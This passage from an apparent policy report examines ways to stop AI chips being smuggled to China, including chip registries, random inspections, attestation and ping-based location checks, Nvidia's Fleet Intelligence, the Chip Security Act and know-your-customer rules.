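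Starting the record at the factory would cover domestic sales such as Lenovo's. Ansari describes a registry that follows chips from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. The first entries would be fairly easy to collect, because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips more advanced than 14 nanometers in 2023. Ansari rates the registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide registry as part of a system for halting very large training runs. That would need an international agreement, whereas the other proposals need only US rules.

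In the US versions of the registry, BIS would hold the data. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving accredited private auditors secure access to the export records they need.

### Records that already exist

The closest thing to a registry covers a small group of foreign data centers. BIS can approve an operator in advance as a "Data Center Validated End User" so that exporters can supply it without a license for each shipment. In return, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the operator must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. But BIS approves these operators because it trusts them, so the best records cover the places where diversion is least likely. The general record-keeping rules do not require anyone else to keep inventory logs.

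BIS also requires reports after the delivery of certain high-performance computers. Grunewald and Fist modeled their draft on another BIS rule, which sets special reporting requirements for thermal imaging cameras. A duty to report where sensitive equipment went would therefore not be new to exporters. Grunewald and Fist expect that the larger sellers of AI chips already track most of the information they would have to report.

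The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary verify the ownership and location of exported chips, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Grunewald and Fist think BIS already has enough authority to require notifications.

### Comparing the entries with real chips

A registry is useful for detection only if someone checks its entries against other evidence. If one had existed in 2025, it would presumably have listed Company-1 as the owner of thousands of servers in Southeast Asia. Super Micro's sales records already showed this, and prosecutors say it was false.

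Analysts can check some registry entries against other records, without inspecting the chips. They could look for a serial number that appears in two countries, or a reseller that keeps buying chips but never reports a sale. They could also compare the number of chips registered at an address with its power supply, which might have exposed the data center in the Keelung case. These checks take little effort, but they detect only careless false entries. Someone has to inspect the chips to detect false entries that are consistent with each other.

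Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to taxation, where the authorities audit past returns to catch evasion. Such audits don't find people who never filed a return. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors in the 1980s concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. A registry has the same weakness, because a random draw from it can't select a chip that was never registered.

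### Random return requests

Inspectors can visit the chips, or the owner can send the chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe the second option in four steps:

1. BIS sets up the registry of serial numbers and owners.
2. BIS or an accredited auditor picks serial numbers at random.
3. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to send each chip, by an established courier, to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office.
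4. Staff there compare the chip's identifiers with the records and send it back.

If the chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or doesn't arrive at all, BIS investigates or inspects the site. Under the 2023 plan, BIS could also investigate previous owners and temporarily bar the current owner from buying more chips. If the chip is in someone else's data center, the owner has to arrange the return with the operator.

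Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived. This is weaker evidence in Southeast Asia, which is a few hours by air from southern China, so 24 hours would be safer than 48. The courier's record of where the parcel started is a useful second check.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as an on-site inspection, and checks of export documents as "low". These ratings are their own judgments, not test results. A "high" rating seems generous unless the staff can recognize a replica or a genuine chip with another chip's serial number, which Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge would take training. Inspectors could also power up the chip and use attestation to confirm its identity. The 2023 plan included a plug-in scanner to read the chip's ID and a camera to look for tampering, for about $10,000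 in total.

### The burden on data centers

Advocates of return requests argue that a few more removals would hardly matter because data centers already replace failed GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing center, which found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year, or nine in every 2,000. The 2023 plan would inspect one chip in 2,000 each year, so it would increase removals by about 11%.

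This ratio is less favorable than CNAS originally expected. With no public failure data for these chips in data centers, the 2023 paper assumed that about 100 in 2,000 would need replacing each year, or 13 in the most optimistic case. The measured rate is lower than both, but it comes from only about five replacements a year at a center that used its GPUs lightly. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, found that the A100s were busy about half the time and the H100s about a fifth. Chips in commercial clusters are used more heavily and probably need replacing more often.

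Each removal also causes downtime, which the replacement rate does not measure. Taking out one GPU usually means shutting down the whole server, and Cui and colleagues report that restarting a server, including the wait for running jobs to finish, could take up to 48 hours. If one eight-GPU server for every 2,000 chips is out of use for 48 hours each year, the owner loses 384 of 17.5 million GPU-hours, or about 0.002%. The servers in the study were already unavailable 0.5% of the time, more than 200 times as much.

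The burden is small for a large operator, even on pessimistic assumptions. It is greater for a company with a single server, which probably has no spare GPUs. BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve, and the 2023 budget included 100 chips for this purpose. Newer hardware could complicate the returns, because in some of Nvidia's Blackwell systems two GPUs and a host processor share one board, and the owner would have to send all three.

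### How many chips to check

Sampling can work because the smuggling that worries governments most involves many chips. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* points out that officials could never track millions of chips by hand, but the most worrying uses need thousands running for weeks. A random sample is likely to include at least one of those chips.

The formula for spot checks in Company-1's warehouse applies here too, with *f* now standing for the share of registered chips that are missing. But it assumed that inspectors recognize every fake they test. If a check on a missing chip reveals the problem only with probability *d*, the chance that *n* checks find at least one becomes

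1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the chips are missing and BIS makes 60 checks, the result depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance of noticing a missing chip when checking it (*d*) | Chance that 60 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0 | 0% |

In the bottom row, the inspector reads only stickers and the replica has the right sticker, so checking more chips does not help.

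The formula assumes that BIS chooses chips at random from a stock so large that removing one hardly changes the share that is missing. It also assumes that checks succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. If *d* = 0.5 means that an inspector spots half of the replicas, the 78% is right. But it could instead mean an even chance that the smuggler's replicas fool every inspector. Sixty checks would then catch a replica only 48% of the time, and no number of checks could raise that above 50%. A few thorough tests may therefore be a better use of money than many quick ones.

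CNAS used the same formula with *d* = 1 and solved it for *n*. To have a 90% chance of noticing that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of one million, BIS would need 229 checks. Doing this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounds to 500. If the same number were missing from a stock of ten million, BIS would need about ten times as many checks.

Smaller schemes could easily escape such a program. In the Keelung case, about 590 B300s allegedly reached China. If they were part of a registered stock of ten million, 5,000 random checks a year would have only a 26% chance of selecting any of them. But 74 of that buyer's 130 servers were allegedly gone, so three random requests to the company would have had a 92% chance of hitting a missing server. BIS would do better to check a few chips from every sizable owner than to sample from the whole stock. CNAS likewise suggests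 more checks on risky buyers and fewer on trusted cloud companies.

Random checks could also improve estimates of how many chips are smuggled. Suppose that 140,000 chips, Grunewald and Fist's central estimate for 2024, were missing from a registered stock of ten million. If the checks were reliable, checking 5,000 chips at random would find about 70 missing. That would imply a total of roughly 110,000 to 170,000, a far narrower range than Grunewald and Fist's. The estimate would still leave out chips that were never registered, but it would be measured rather than extrapolated from news reports.

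### Chips already sold and foreign resellers

A new registry would start with a large gap, because several million controlled chips are already in use. The 2025 draft would apply only to transfers after a starting date, so a server that an owner bought in 2024 and kept would never appear. BIS could ask manufacturers for past serial numbers and first buyers, but some of those buyers will have since resold the chips. The gap would shrink as newer chips replaced older ones, but it would still matter for years because even old A100 servers remain in demand on the Chinese black market.

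Getting foreign resellers to cooperate is a more serious problem. Most diversion probably happens after a sale abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald concede that covering re-exports would require help from resellers and governments, which may not be available everywhere. Singapore, for example, does not enforce the US chip controls. Grunewald and Fist reply that failing to report would itself break US export rules, and that BIS could punish a reseller by putting it on the Entity List and advising Nvidia to stop supplying it. This would work on a company that wants to stay in business, but would do little against a front company set up for a few orders. BIS also had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in 2025.

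A registry can be useful even when a reseller doesn't report a sale. If a Malaysian distributor resells 200 servers without reporting it, the distributor remains their registered owner and receives the next return request. It then has to produce the chip or explain where it went. This would give an honest distributor a strong reason to report sales promptly and keep good records of its buyers. In the Singapore case, Aperia would have remained responsible for the 917 servers it allegedly resold.

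### False entries, secrecy and cost

Smugglers already produce false leases and end-user statements, and they would often make false entries in a registry too. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger in which past entries are hard to alter, but this would not prevent someone from entering false information in the first place.

False entries can still help investigators, because they name a particular chip, owner and place that someone can check. Entries for lost and scrapped chips need the most scrutiny, because they exclude those chips from future requests. As a rough check, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year at the 0.45% replacement rate. If the owner reported 500 scrapped in a year, BIS should ask to inspect the scrapped chips.

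Companies would have good reason to want the registry kept confidential. Competitors could use a list of who owns which chips, and where, to see how fast a company was expanding, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to choose which buildings to target. US agencies already keep export filings from the public for commercial and security reasons, so confidential handling is possible. But the 2025 draft has companies email their reports as spreadsheets, which seems careless for such a sensitive list. Buyers of used chips could use a lookup service to check whether the seller is the registered owner of the chip with a given serial number, without seeing the rest of the registry.

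The estimated cost is modest. CNAS estimates that a pilot would cost under $1 million and a full program $10.9 million for 500 inspections a year, or $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of the full program's cost is fixed and covers three central staff, one person in each of 30 offices, equipment and the spare chips. Each inspection adds about $200.

That $200 looks too low, because it includes shipping and handling for a chip that CNAS values at $40,000, apparently without insurance. Avellar and Grunewald also expect posts to need secure storage and trained staff. At $2,000 each, 5,000 inspections would bring the total to about $21 million a year. BIS's whole export enforcement budget was $55 million in 2024, so it could hardly fund the program without more money. For comparison, $21 million would buy about 90 servers at the price in the Thai order.

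## On-chip attestation, location checks and the Chip Security Act

A registry can list a server in Kuala Lumpur, but someone has to check that it is there, and the New York case suggests that serial-number stickers are poor evidence. The chips can provide better evidence. In attestation, a chip proves its identity cryptographically, using a secret key that its maker built into it. If a computer at a known location times the reply, the delay also shows the maximum distance to the chip. Nvidia already offers software based on these two ideas, and Congress may soon order the Commerce Department to require some kind of location check for exported AI chips.

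### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation uses pairs of linked numbers called keys. A chip signs messages with its secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. It works as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives each chip its own secret key, which stays inside the chip.
2. The maker issues a certificate, signed with the maker's own key, stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
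3. When someone wants to check the chip, a computer called the verifier sends it a random number, the challenge.
4. The chip signs the challenge and returns the signature with its certificate.
5. The verifier checks the certificate with the maker's public key, and the signature with the chip's.

Each challenge is different, so an old reply can't be reused. In Nvidia's version, according to its May 2026 technical introduction, the signed reply also contains measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in software). A remote Nvidia service compares these with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks for it.

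A correct reply proves that a particular genuine chip is switched on. The replicas in Company-1's warehouse did not work, so they could not have replied. A real server with another server's sticker on it could reply, but only under its own identity, so an inspector who compared that identity with the sales records would notice the swap. Attestation also avoids a weakness of the hardware check in Cisco's network equipment, which ran inside devices that the counterfeiters had. With attestation, the verifier decides whether to accept the reply, and it can be in another country.

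The reply does not prove where the chip is. An H200 in Shenzhen has the same key and certificate as it would in Singapore, so its reply is equally valid. The reply also does not show who is using the chip, since an operator can rent it to anyone with an internet connection.

### Turning a delay into a distance

Timing helps with the first of these gaps. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, and it has to reach the chip and come back. If a reply takes *t* milliseconds, then

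distance to the chip ≤ 100*t* km

The timing starts from a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. With a landmark server in Singapore, the results would be:

| Reply time | Farthest the chip can be | What this says about China |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | The chip is not there. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | The chip is still too close to be in China |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | The chip could just be in Shenzhen |
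| 40 ms | 4,000 km | The chip could be in Shenzhen or Shanghai, or still in Singapore |

The formula gives only a maximum. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to calculate its signature. Every extra millisecond makes the chip look up to 100 km farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is poor evidence that it has moved. (Strictly, the limit that physics guarantees is 150*t* km, because light is faster in a vacuum than in glass. A 2 ms reply still excludes Shenzhen by a wide margin.)

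The position of the landmark servers therefore matters. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 14 ms. If the real route took twice the minimum, the reply would arrive after 28 ms, and an honest data center in Bangkok could not prove to the Singapore server that its chips weren't in Shenzhen. A landmark server in Bangkok would solve the problem. Taiwan needs even closer landmarks, because Taipei is only about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, and a reply would have to reach a server in Taipei within 2.5 ms to rule out Fuzhou. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

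Timing-based location checks suit data centers better than GPS, whose signals are too weak to get through the walls, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. They also don't reveal the chip's exact position, as GPS would, or anything about the data it is processing.

A capable opponent can attack both timing and attestation, so a good reply is strong evidence rather than proof. To make such attacks harder, Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find. That standard seems reasonable for a front company but may be too low for a government determined to get the chips.

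### Chips that do not answer

A diverted chip is more likely to send no report than to report that it is in Shenzhen, so a location system has to treat a missing report as a warning sign. But chips also fail to report for innocent reasons, mainly because they are still boxed. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can respond only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so location checks do not cover shipping and storage.

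Much of the diversion in the court cases happened during that period. A courier flew Hsu's first baseboards to Hong Kong soon after collecting them, and a logistics company allegedly repacked Company-1's servers for China soon after they reached Southeast Asia. Megaspeed reportedly would not open some of its boxes for Nvidia, and the chips inside could not have responded to a landmark server either.

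A deadline for the first reply would shorten the blind period. Suppose Super Micro had required every server to send its first reply from Company-1's data center within 60 days of delivery. The servers that allegedly left for China between late April and mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, several weeks before the auditors counted 2,107 machines. Those servers would have been gone by then, but Super Micro could have stopped the later orders.

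Timed replies would also suit staged deliveries like those in the Keelung case. The B300 chips in that case belong to a generation that supports attestation in Nvidia's software. Super Micro could have waited for replies from the first batch before releasing the second, without relying on an inspection report by an Nvidia manager whom prosecutors accuse of helping the buyer.

US investigators have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, which cites two people with direct knowledge. They do this only for selected shipments already under investigation, so the trackers can provide evidence for existing cases but rarely lead to new ones.

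Chips that break down will cause false alarms. At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a stock of three million chips would lose about 13,500 a year, or 260 a week. BIS has far too few officers abroad to investigate each one, but it would not need to. Broken chips usually stop responding one at a time while those around them keep responding, so BIS could distinguish them from a whole order that never responds.

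### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Researchers have built a prototype of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" and give no figures for its accuracy. The prototype shows that existing chips can support this kind of check without new hardware, but not how well the method would work across millions of chips whose owners may be hostile.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software that data center customers could choose to install. Nvidia described it as a tool for keeping GPUs healthy, which would report power use, temperature and errors. Nvidia did not mention location checks in the announcement and said its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology. Avellar and Grunewald, citing Reuters, write that Nvidia was also developing a way to estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell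 chips.

The software became generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Its dashboard groups chips by the place where the customer enrolled them, which on its own is only the customer's claim about their location. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system now uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be.

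In November, Nvidia began to make the software compulsory for some customers. It first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider expansion of its compliance programs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will also continue to check some customers' sites in person after delivery.

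This is probably the most useful step that any company has taken against diversion, but it has large gaps:

- The software monitors just over 100,000 GPUs. That is fewer than the 157,000 or so in Epoch AI's list of chips that allegedly left the legal supply chain. The new requirement should raise the number, but Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).
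- Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It would not have covered the H100s and H200s in the Houston case, and the software does not support the A100s in the Tampa case at all.
- The requirement applies to neoclouds. Megaspeed would have had to install the software, but a real-estate company in Florida would not.
- Nvidia designed the tool for customers who want it. The customer installs and manages it, which is fine for spotting overheated chips but awkward for catching the customer.

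Fleet Intelligence could still have continuously counted the GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, where Nvidia's count reportedly left about 50,000 unaccounted for. If every installed chip had to respond to a daily check, Nvidia would see a gap of that size within weeks, when it could still refuse the next order.

### CSET's assessment

The most thorough independent review is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It compares methods of location verification by four criteria: whether a regulator can verify the result, how accurate the method is, how secure it is, and how easy it is to repeat. Timed replies, which CSET calls ping-based verification, and physical inspections do best. CSET recommends a central ping-based system, with inspectors to follow up its leads.

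CSET ranks this system above video inspections and above having owners mail in their chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests and timed replies equally high. CSET's order makes more sense for routine use, because a landmark server can check a chip every day, while each return request takes the chip out of service. Return requests may still be a good second check when a reply is missing.

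Voltgrid News, citing CSET, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At 100 km per millisecond, that is a timing error of only a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, which is mostly what enforcing the export rules requires, but it can't show that a server is in the building on the lease, since a large city can have dozens of data centers within 32 km.

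CSET concludes that location verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", while Avellar and Grunewald, who support the method, call it relatively low compared with chipmakers' profits. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper server estimate works out to about $4 per chip per year across three million chips.

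Those estimates come from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from IAPS, the institute where Grunewald works. They leave out the staff needed to investigate missing replies, who could easily cost more than the servers, judging by the budget of about $11 million a year for CNAS's random inspections.

One organization should know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. CSET's best suggestion is that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia currently runs Fleet Intelligence itself, so the company that sells the chips would also be the first to learn that a big customer's chips were missing. Nvidia did not stop supplying Megaspeed until about four months after Super Micro had put it on hold. An independent operator would have had no sales to lose by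 acting sooner.

### The Chip Security Act

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight representatives from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The original bill required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

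This reporting duty has attracted less attention than the tracking, but it might have mattered more in the Megaspeed case. It could have brought BIS in during the four months after Super Micro put a hold on the company and before Nvidia decided to stop supplying it. But a failed compliance check may not count as "credible evidence", and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to wait until it knew more.

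The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic with no legal training, quotes the main passages. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a security mechanism for any covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable "reliable verification" of whether the chip has gone to a prohibited destination.

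The bill allows several kinds of mechanism but requires only one. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three: site inspections, location signals from the chip, and company attestations, which are signed statements by a business rather than cryptographic replies from a chip. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. If it accepted company attestations alone, the law would add little to the end-user declarations that Hsu has admitted falsifying.

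Rehman objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The New York case supports this objection, since surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun changing labels the day before an announced inspection. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline far too long and notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines. CSET would probably accept a slower schedule, since it recommends letting companies try different methods and having BIS choose among them after a test period. The bill's flexible wording would allow this approach.

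The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, and this requirement could matter more than the deadline. A chipmaker that wanted the weakest option could argue that signals from the chip were not yet feasible on that day, which could turn the technical dispute between Congress and the industry into a legal one.

The bill would leave some gaps even with the best mechanism. It would not require one on an exported chip that stays with its current owner at its current site, or on a chip sold for use in the United States. Lenovo believed the chips it first sold to Hsu were for use there. Chipmakers could close the second gap by putting the same firmware on every chip they sell.

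### Nvidia's private view and the industry's objections

Supporters of the bill argue that the technology already exists. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. In March 2026, however, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

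Foster says that Nvidia has been more positive in private. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026, in an interview summarized by Newsroom America, that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so his account is not neutral evidence. But it fits what Nvidia has done since. The company requires foreign customers to run location-checking software, which makes it hard to maintain that such software is impossible.

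The industry's better argument is that a feasible method may still not be reliable enough to require by law. No one has run delay-based checks on millions of chips with hostile owners. A requirement that Nvidia can meet may also be harder for a smaller chipmaker without comparable software. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), by a former Republican congressman, argues for keeping such provisions out of the annual defense bill to avoid harming the US chip industry.

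Foreign buyers might look for chips that do not report to an American server, but location checks could help honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November 2026 licensing rule was holding up customers who had already passed proper screening. He would gladly promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. If BIS gave faster licences to buyers whose chips respond regularly to location checks, companies like his would get something in return for the trouble.

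The bill can be justified even if its method is imperfect. Dorsey (2026) makes a conservative case for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, complaining that "we have no idea where" chips go. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, similarly told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. The present system relies heavily on papers and labels, which smugglers have found easy to fake. A signed and timed reply from the chip is much harder to fake, and at a few dollars per chip per year it would be worth having even if it caught only careless smugglers.

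### Backdoors, kill switches and Beijing

Security critics worry that remote checks could also make possible backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and kill switches, which let someone disable a chip from a distance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Nvidia said in August 2025 that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and argued that its chips should have neither feature because hackers could exploit either.

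A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and send it back. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to Nvidia that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the passage it quotes, which says that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. The government could not use the bill to demand one, but under that passage a chipmaker could still add one, and Congress could still order one later.

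The fear of a later order has some basis. In 2025 Foster planned a bill that would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting up, and IAPS suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted places. Even without a kill switch, a system that receives signals from millions of chips would attract hackers, because its records would show roughly where the world's AI computing power is and how much each site has. Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence software that customers install can only read data, not change settings. It has published the source code so customers can check that claim, but they still have to trust Nvidia with the data the software sends.

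Tech Policy Press published a different objection, that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving a US company's customers there, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and better timing will not change it. Location checks can show that chips have not left an approved country, but the cloud provider has to find out who rents them. The same article says that tracking is not feasible at scale, which is less convincing now that Nvidia is preparing to require it.

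Beijing has the most obvious reason to object. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. China's best argument is that Nvidia has to obey US law. A Chinese company that buys an H20 cannot inspect everything inside it and has to trust Nvidia that a future update will only report a location. An American bank would probably not accept the same arrangement with a Chinese supplier. The bill also appears to cover chips sold to China under licence, so the United States could learn where legal Chinese buyers keep their computers.

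China's security complaint may be valid, but it also serves the country's industrial policy of reducing dependence on US chips. Even a well-drafted guarantee against kill switches would therefore probably not persuade Beijing. Chinese buyers who turn away from legal Nvidia chips may instead buy domestic chips, or older smuggled ones that cannot report their location.

### The defense bill for 2027

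Congress has passed a defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year for more than half a century, so supporters of smaller bills like to attach them to it. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). House and Senate leaders then agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December.

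Scott did so shortly before his committee questioned Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia had announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement three days earlier. The timing suggests that the company wanted to show it could act without a law, or perhaps to influence what the law would require.

As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text. According to Faisal, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it still seems to allow either a strong or a weak mechanism. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three measures, wants every exported chip tagged "so we can tell what country it goes to". A warehouse inventory would not necessarily show that. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's one-year deadline, the Commerce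 Department will have until December 2027 to decide which kind of check exporters must use.

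## Know-your-customer rules, licences and enforcement

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a seller to find out who the buyer is and act on warning signs, called red flags, before handing over the chips. A landmark server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, but only after the chip is installed.

### What a seller is supposed to know

US export rules define "knowledge" more broadly than ordinary speech does. A seller has it if it is sure that the chips will go to a forbidden user, or if it is aware of a high probability that they will. Investigators can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller ignored facts it knew or deliberately avoided learning others.

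BIS publishes a list of red flags in a supplement to the export regulations. Some concern the buyer, such as a reluctance to discuss the end use, little or no business background, or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business. (BIS's example is a small bakery that wants sophisticated lasers.) Others concern the delivery, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination. A seller that sees a red flag has to inquire, and can go ahead with the sale if it resolves the doubt. Otherwise it must hold the goods back or take the matter to BIS.

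A seller is also not allowed to "self-blind" by avoiding information that might stop a sale. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from talking about the end use.

Some of the court cases closely match the list of red flags. Janford Realtor, a real-estate company in Tampa, allegedly bought supercomputers. In the Houston case, the export declarations named an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. But a red flag works only if the person who sees it wants to act on it, and in Tampa the man selling the supercomputers allegedly knew where they were going.

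On 13 May 2025, BIS added guidance on the diversion of AI chips. Its warning signs include a customer who bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. BIS advised sellers to check a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation, and to evaluate the data center.

Three months before Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 servers in Company-1's warehouse, BIS had issued the guidance telling sellers to ask about electricity. Such guidance creates no new offence, but it makes it harder for sellers to argue later that they had no reason to be suspicious.

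### Who is liable after a resale

A company that exports a chip without a required licence can face a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. Once somebody resells the chip, the earlier sellers are much better protected, because the "knowledge" standard then applies to them.

The reseller is liable wherever it is, because US export law "follows the goods", as Avellar and Grunewald note. BIS by itself can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company, but a criminal case needs an indictment by the Justice Department and usually an extradition. Chang, one of the three men first charged in the New York case, is still a fugitive.

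Legal responsibility is clearest for the companies that are hardest to punish. A front company in Southeast Asia may have no assets to pay a fine. Nvidia and Super Micro could pay, but they can often say truthfully that they did not know the chips would be smuggled. Stricter know-your-customer rules would narrow that defense by requiring large sellers to learn more about their buyers.

### Enhanced checks and outside auditors

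In ordinary KYC, the seller mostly collects documents and details such as a company's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks for cases that BIS defines as high-risk. The seller would collect the names of owners, directors and major shareholders, the intended use and the address of the data center. It would then check these against government lists, including the Entity List and the Unverified List, which names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.

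Such a comparison would have missed the orders allegedly placed for Megaspeed through other companies. The proposal therefore includes ownership tracing, in which commercial software searches corporate filings for links between the buyer and restricted companies. The software can miss these links in countries that publish little about who owns companies.

Ownership already matters for AI chips because the licence requirement covers any company with a Chinese parent. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule extending its controls on restricted goods in general to affiliates of certain listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Sellers have less reason to buy good ownership data while the rule is suspended.

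The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of the main checks that rely on people and records.

| Check | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced KYC before the sale | Medium | It does not follow the chips afterwards |
| Independent audit of a seller's KYC | Medium | The seller has to report which customers need one |
| Comparing the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | A front company can claim a suitable business |
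| Audit of the computing power a cloud provider supplies | Medium | A customer can use several providers |
| Live video inspection of a data center | Medium | Someone could fake the video |
| Visit to the data center | High | Cost and intrusiveness |

"Medium" means that a check gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated opponent can get around it. "Low" means that an opponent with moderate resources can defeat it alone. These standards make sense for state-backed buyers, but several alleged schemes were much cruder. The only check in the table rated "Low" is comparing the order with the buyer's business, yet it would have flagged Janford in minutes.

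Since the supplier in Tampa was allegedly part of the scheme, someone outside the company would have had to make that comparison. This is the best argument for audits. BIS would accredit export auditors, who would check that sellers had traced owners, resolved red flags and not avoided information. Onni Aarne and Grunewald set out a plan for such auditors in March 2026. No accreditation system exists yet.

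An audit requirement might apply to any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in twelve months. BIS would run an online platform that compared the audit reports with licences and shipping records and flagged any large customer without a report. That comparison would still miss Lenovo's first sale to Hao Global, because a sale within the United States creates no export record. To catch such sales, BIS would also need domestic sales figures.

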